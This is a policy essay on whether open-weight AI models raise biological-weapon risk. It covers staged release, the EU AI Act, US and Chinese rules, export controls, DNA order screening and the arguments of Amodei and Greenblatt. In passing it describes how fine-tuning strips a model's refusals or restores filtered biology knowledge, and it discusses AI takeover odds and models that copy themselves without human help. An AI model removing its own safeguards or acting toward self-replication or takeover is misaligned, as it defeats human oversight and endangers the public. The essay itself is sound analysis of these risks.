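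These rules leave out people working alone, amateur biologists, and probably small companies that can't demonstrate the required controls. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories covers only universities in the United States, so a university group elsewhere would have to qualify another way. A hosted model, however permissive, doesn't help hospitals that must keep patient data in-house or scientists who need their own copy of the weights.

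Checking customers also has limits. The users in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and some might have looked like ideal applicants. An identity check would have made it harder for them to hide where they worked, but it can't reveal what an approved scientist intends to do later. If someone abuses the model, though, OpenAI can investigate and end their access.

### How staging fails

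Staged release works only if the weights stay private until the last step. Meta lost control of LLaMA because it had given approved researchers the weights themselves, so one careless or dishonest recipient was enough to end the restriction. A developer that offers the model as a hosted service avoids this weakness but must still protect the weights from theft. Theft could be worse than a planned release, because the thief might have the model while defenders do not. DeepSeek's policy includes measures against theft, and any developer that relies on staging needs them too.

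A rival can make the remaining stages nearly pointless by publishing an equivalent model first, as the graduate students did with GPT-2. The four-month lag suggests that this can happen to a leading closed model in about four months. For a model only slightly ahead of other open ones, it could take weeks.

Some stages are too short to reveal much. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) dates the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, and GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that people could download it from a Monday later that month. The hosted stage therefore lasted eleven days at most. That is long enough to find common faults, but far shorter than the eight-week laboratory trial of novices. One of the researchers whom Anthropic investigated also used Claude for longer than that, over several weeks.

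How much a developer should learn from a quiet stage depends on how likely that stage was to reveal a problem. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its tests missed a serious danger in biology. If a long hosted stage would reveal half of such dangers, and reveals none, the remaining chance is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%.

If the stage is so short that it would reveal only one danger in ten, the remaining chance is

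(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) = 9.1%,

and the developer has learned almost nothing. A longer stage helps only if somebody is looking for the problem. Six months of monitoring for spam would not reduce the 10% at all.

Finally, a company may delay releasing a model's weights to make money, while saying that it is being cautious. While the weights are private, customers have to buy access from the developer, and other hosts can't undercut its price. Inc. Russia notes that business customers could become more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud service if the company keeps its best models closed. DeepSeek may well be motivated by both caution and profit, and an outsider can't easily distinguish the two.

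Developers could show whether a delay is for safety or commercial reasons by announcing, before each stage, what they will test, how long the test should take and what result would lead to the next step. If the result is good and the company still withholds the weights, it should have to explain why. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* goes further, proposing that American companies get legal protection to cooperate on security and in return publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. A schedule would make commercial delays harder to disguise. It would also put pressure on the evaluators to finish on time, so they would need the power to postpone a release.

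## What governments can require

A company's release policy binds only that company, which can change it at any time. Governments can set rules for every developer under their authority, for the websites and cloud companies that distribute models, and for the firms that sell biological materials. Rules for developers apply while one organisation still holds the weights. Rules for distributors apply once there are copies, and usually reach only those held by law-abiding companies. A supplier of biological materials can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

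### The EU's duties for large models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding rules for general-purpose models, such as language models that can do many different tasks. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of its paperwork, including detailed technical documentation. They lose this exemption if the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its training took fewer.

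A common rule of thumb for language models is

calculations = 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text.

A model that uses 40 billion weights for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. With 50 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross the threshold. The subject of the training text makes no difference. The largest version of the DNA model Evo 2 has about 40 billion weights and trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, which required roughly a fifth of the threshold. Evo 2 also may not count as a general-purpose model. The Act's main test therefore covers the largest chatbots but is a poor way to identify specialised biological models.

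Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, including by attacking their safeguards. They also have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

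A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the duties. Companies that sign it agree to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for every such model, and to choose safeguards that suit their release plans and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The Code suggests measures such as keeping the weights private at first. It also uses a marginal-risk argument, excusing a developer from its security measures if people can already download a more capable model. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act still applies to the company.

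Neither the Act nor the Code forbids open weights. A developer has to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, and for an open-weight model it cannot rely on filters or account bans to reduce that risk. This standard is demanding if the Commission enforces it strictly, but weak if the Commission accepts tests of a model that still refuses harmful requests.

The law is also less useful after publication. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the order would not remove existing copies. The duties also mostly don't apply to people who alter a model, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat them as the new developer only if they use more than a third as much computing as the original training did. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, an attacker needed only 0.06% as much text as the original training used to restore some of the missing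 biology. Someone who did this to a large model and uploaded the result would be far below the computing threshold.

### The American review leaves open weights out

In a July 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict those then available. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for later models. It proposed that officials collect evidence, assess it, and be ready to act. NTIA wrote the report under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

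Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* explains that developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Agencies select the models based on their hacking ability, and the order prohibits using the framework to create mandatory licences or permits.

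Open models were exempt from the White House's AI review when it showed companies the details in August. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that officials are asking to review only closed American models with the most advanced hacking ability, although they might ask for an open model later if its abilities jumped. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

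The review therefore does not cover an open-weight model with strong biology skills, both because the model is open and because the review selects models for their hacking ability. A closed model that was outstanding at virology but average at hacking would not qualify either.

Developers can't easily tell what the thresholds are, because the White House has kept the framework secret. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some tests have to be classified but argues that the thresholds don't. Export rules for encryption, for example, long set a public limit on key length while officials kept their own methods secret. In biology, officials could similarly publish the score or skill that leads to a review without publishing the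 test questions.

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has separate voluntary agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and these do cover biology. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and that its work includes biosecurity. Amazon, which published the leading American open-weight model in December, was not one of the five companies. CAISI can download and test any open-weight model after publication, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then its findings can't affect the release.

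Congress could require independent audits and security testing of the most advanced AI systems. De Mooy describes a bill that would do this, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. In late 2026, federal policy was close to NTIA's earlier advice not to restrict open-weight models, but the government did less of the monitoring that NTIA had recommended alongside it.

### China's guidance

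China's rules matter more than most here because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The country's main general document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) from TC260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards. TC260 has published a new edition every year since 2024. This one gives much more attention to AI agents than earlier editions did, and it has separate guidance for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI.

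The framework is not binding. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies. His interviewer says that it strengthens the security of the open-source ecosystem and lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open models. These prohibitions could influence companies in China but have no force over someone who downloads Kimi in another country.

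Binding rules may follow. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system built on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard, but it covers the safety of AI agents, not biology. If China required developers to test a model with its refusals removed before publishing it, that would do more about the best open models than any rule Washington could write, because the test would happen before anyone could download the model. DeepSeek's December policy includes a version of this idea, and the framework gives regulators a basis to ask other companies for the same.

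Uren (2026) reported in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the Chinese government was also apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Weights published online can be downloaded from other countries, so strict export restrictions would stop Chinese developers from publishing their best weights. The motive would probably be commercial or strategic rather than biosecurity, but the effect on access to biological help would be the same.

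### Export controls and published weights

An export control requires a licence before someone sends a technology abroad. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used one on two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

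The control worked because Anthropic held the only copies and could turn them off. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the June letter would have changed almost nothing. American export rules also generally don't apply to technology that is already public, so publishing a model tends to remove both the legal and the practical basis for the control. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

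Governments can restrict the supply of chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which few companies make. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Trump administration issued rules on 16 November 2026 to limit remote access to advanced American chips, because Chinese developers can rent them in other countries. Such limits may delay the next generation of Chinese models, both open and closed, but they don't affect weights that are already public. They also slow all of a developer's work, including the harmless parts, so they are a crude way to reduce biological risks.

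### Rules for hosts

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, and many use them through cloud companies instead of downloading them. A government could require a download site to remove models that fail a safety test, to remove copies altered so that they no longer refuse requests, or to check who is requesting the most capable ones. It could require cloud companies to filter dangerous biology questions or keep records. These rules would affect people who want the easiest option, including many novices. A determined user could look elsewhere, as people did when LLaMA leaked.

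Suppose a Chinese company has published a model that American officials later consider dangerous. The table shows which copies two possible rules would reach.

| Where the copy is | Ban on use by US companies | Removal order to a US download site |
|---|---|---|
| Servers of a US company that uses the model | Yes | No |
| A US cloud company that sells access | Yes | No |
| A US download site | Only if the ban covers hosting | Yes |
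| A download site in China | No | No |
| A private person's computer | No | No |

The case in the last row matters most for biological misuse, and neither rule covers it. An officer with a warrant could seize that computer, but would need a reason to look at it.

The White House considered a less direct rule in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Few companies could honestly give such a guarantee, so many would have stopped hosting the models. That would have reduced casual access, but it would also have moved some legitimate users from hosts that can keep records to private copies that nobody monitors.

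### The proposal to bar Chinese models

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported that parts of the administration were again pushing to keep American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Officials had considered several ways of doing this the year before. The Commerce Department could have put the developers on its Entity List, which would cut off American access to them without a licence. Security agencies could have published a warning, and supply-chain rules could have covered the models. Officials who opposed regulation stopped all of these efforts.

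By November the government had still not restricted the models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials were discussing a weaker measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

The case for a ban is mainly about dependence on China. A congressional report in November found that American companies relied on Chinese models, partly because American ones can cost up to 30 times as much per token. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's evidence from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, where 60% of American token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes copies that companies run on their own servers. Uren finds the report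 vague about specific security risks and prefers its proposal to support American open-weight models.

The lack of records of private copies would also make a ban harder to enforce. An inspector could check a cloud company's invoices but would have little evidence to examine if a business ran the model on its own computers. According to Tom's Hardware, downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Large companies would probably comply anyway, because they have auditors and lawyers and could lose government contracts.

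A more basic problem with banning business use to prevent biological misuse is that the ban targets the wrong users. A delivery company that uses a Chinese model to answer customers is not the danger, and procurement rules would not deter someone planning an attack. The ban also wouldn't cover American open-weight models, although a model's country of origin doesn't affect how much biological information it can provide. It could increase the danger if American developers responded by publishing more capable weights to fill the gap. A ban might reduce the danger indirectly if lost sales left Chinese developers with less money for training, but that effect is speculative and would be slow.

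### The industry letter

The companies' letter of July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), was a response to this debate. Early reports counted about 70 signatories, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August. OpenAI signed late. Two days before the date on the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI on the other side.

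The letter acknowledges that open weights have "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace, but it argues against prohibiting open weights for several reasons. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. When many people can examine a model, they find and fix more of its faults. Closed models can fail too, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter therefore argues that governments should respond to demonstrated harms and not assume that closed models are safer.

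The letter's argument about defenders is persuasive for computer security, the only field in which the letter develops it. A defender who finds a software flaw with an open model can often fix it in days and send the fix to everyone. In biology, which the letter doesn't discuss, a defender who understands a new virus still has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and deliver it. A model might speed up development a great deal, but testing, manufacturing and delivery much less.

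The comparison with open-source software is also limited, because nobody can read billions of weights to see what a model does, as a programmer can with source code. Outsiders mostly learn about a model by testing it, and they can test closed models too if the developer lets them.

Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when the first harm is small enough to learn from, as with many kinds of fraud, but in biology the first clear demonstration might be an outbreak. The letter would be stronger if it accepted controlled evidence, such as a laboratory trial, as a reason to act before anyone is hurt.

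Many of the signatories sell chips, rent out servers or build products on open models, so they gain when more models are released with open weights. Their arguments could still be right, and some of the benefits they describe, such as control over one's own data, are real for biologists.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered the letter three days later in a statement published by Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers more control, and he called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He opposed banning American businesses from using open-weight models, arguing that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

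Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He says the testing would have to be worldwide to be effective. He disagrees that giving everyone access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable enough model could let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

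Amodei's argument depends on the speed of attack, and the evidence for that is mixed. Models have improved quickly on written biology tests, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices, though it could not rule out a moderate one. He is describing what future models may do, and says testing should settle the question.

Deciding what should happen when a model fails the test is harder, and supporters of testing and supporters of open weights can disagree about it even if they agree on the test. Amodei's statement doesn't specify which result should stop a release. If regulators required safeguards that survive attempts to remove them, no current method would let a model with dangerous knowledge pass, so mandatory testing would amount to a ban on publishing the most capable weights. If regulators only required a model to refuse dangerous requests, an open-weight model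 could pass, and someone could then remove its safeguards within a day.

Worldwide testing is also a long way off. Amodei thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because it would suffer from them too. It seems plausible that China would exchange test methods, but less plausible that it would delay a Chinese model because an American test found a problem.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how open models are regulated. Axios notes that developers of closed models benefit from more scrutiny of open ones, and David Sacks, who advises the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. A rule that applied equally to both kinds of model would be less vulnerable to this criticism, but a failed test could still prevent an open-weight developer from releasing its model at all.

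### Greenblatt's case for accepting the cost

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who works on the risk of losing control of AI, thinks that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill a great many people on average, but would probably still be worth it. He wrote this in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had such abilities.

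He estimates about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards. Almost all of this comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. He puts the deaths from Covid-19 at about 30 million and thinks that open weights would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. That gives

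30 million × 0.1% = 30,000 deaths a year.

For pandemics of that size to produce Greenblatt's 100,000 expected deaths a year, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%. The rest of his estimate must come from a higher chance or from worse pandemics, and he expects rare extremes to cause most of the harm. A reader who replied to him calculated that past epidemics imply about 2.4 million expected deaths a year at today's population. Adding Greenblatt's figure would raise that by roughly 4%.

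If a life is worth $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. His conclusion changes because of a much bigger risk, that AI systems take control from humans. He puts the chance of this at about 30%, and expects AI to kill about 20% of humanity on average, from takeover and other causes. Open weights let researchers outside AI companies study a model more thoroughly, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks both effects make takeover less likely.

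The benefit doesn't have to be large for the argument to work. With a world population of about 8.2 billion,

100,000 / 8.2 billion = 0.0012%.

If a year of open weights reduced the expected share of people killed by AI from 20% to 19.9988%, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused. An increase of the same size would double the deaths it caused. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. Nobody can measure either effect to within a thousandth of a percentage point, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about which is larger.

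The argument for publishing model weights is weak if AI takeover is very unlikely, or if governments and companies would manage the danger well, because the benefit shrinks with the risk. It would also be weaker if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, since researchers would then get much of the benefit without publication. Governments could influence that access, for example by requiring developers to give vetted researchers deep access.

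Such a release also raises a moral objection, because the people who might die in a pandemic have not agreed to run that risk for the sake of AI research. Greenblatt takes this seriously. He calls such a release a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless a legitimate, impartial body made the decision, and he doesn't campaign for it. He advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against it either, and to press companies to keep their safety promises.

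Greenblatt's conclusion also applies only to models below certain levels of capability. He expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Open weights would probably also become harmful once models can greatly accelerate weapons research. He was writing about the models of mid-2025, so anyone who applies his argument to a new release has to check that the model is below these levels.

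### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Greenblatt also thinks better checks on DNA orders could remove most of the biological risk from models at the level he discusses. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories around the world. Those that screen orders compare each requested sequence with sequences from known dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A person then reviews any suspicious order.

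The check works the same way whichever model the customer used, because the supplier sees only the order. Removing a model's refusals doesn't change what the customer has to buy. The check also applies to people who used no AI, and it requires little more than some paperwork from an honest biologist.

American policy has relied on research funding to spread screening. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise it, add enforcement, and propose ways to cover buyers without federal funding, since grant conditions don't apply to them. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024.

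Screening misses orders placed with suppliers that don't do it, including those in countries without rules. It helps less when a laboratory can make its own DNA or already has the material. A trained scientist at a real institution, like those in Anthropic's five cases, may also have a convincing reason for an order. A list of known dangers may not include something new, which is why Greenblatt expects screening not to be enough once models can substantially help with advanced weapons research. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals did unusually well on SecureBio's task about these checks, so suppliers will need to test their systems against new models regularly.

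Combining safeguards could still make a large difference. Greenblatt guesses that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. Suppose that screening removed 60% of his 100,000 expected deaths and that filtering worked independently of it. The remainder would be

100,000 × 0.4 / 2 = 20,000, or 100,000 × 0.4 / 3 = about 13,000.

These estimates come from multiplying guesses together, but they are why he wants any company that publishes such a model to filter its data and publicly support better screening.

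### RAND's four layers

RAND has proposed a broader strategy against pandemic-scale attacks, which Steph Guerra describes as creating friction along the whole path from an idea to an attack. One layer limits access to information, through model safeguards and managed access. Another keeps dangerous materials from people who shouldn't have them, with DNA screening as the main example. A third uses real-time monitoring to look for signs of misuse early. The last is the ability to respond quickly and identify who was responsible, which may deter some attackers.

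Open weights weaken the information layer and leave the other three mostly intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model safeguards, screening and early detection each stop half of all attempts, independently of one another. The share that gets past all of them is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

Without the model safeguards, the share doubles to 25%. Improving screening so that it stops three-quarters of attempts brings the share back to 12.5%. A government that accepts open weights could therefore make up for the lost safeguard, as long as it improves another one.

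In practice the layers are not independent. A lone novice may fail at each one for the same reason, a lack of skill. A state programme may get past several at once because it has its own experts, materials and machines. Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't slow down a sophisticated state, while early detection and attribution might slow a state down. Attribution is least useful against people who want credit for an attack or don't expect to survive it.

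Detection and response also begin late. Monitoring can reveal that someone is preparing an attack or that a disease is spreading, but a false alarm may be costly, and a slow response may come after many infections. Because detection and response also cover natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, governments would have good reason to pay for them even if open-weight models added nothing to the danger.
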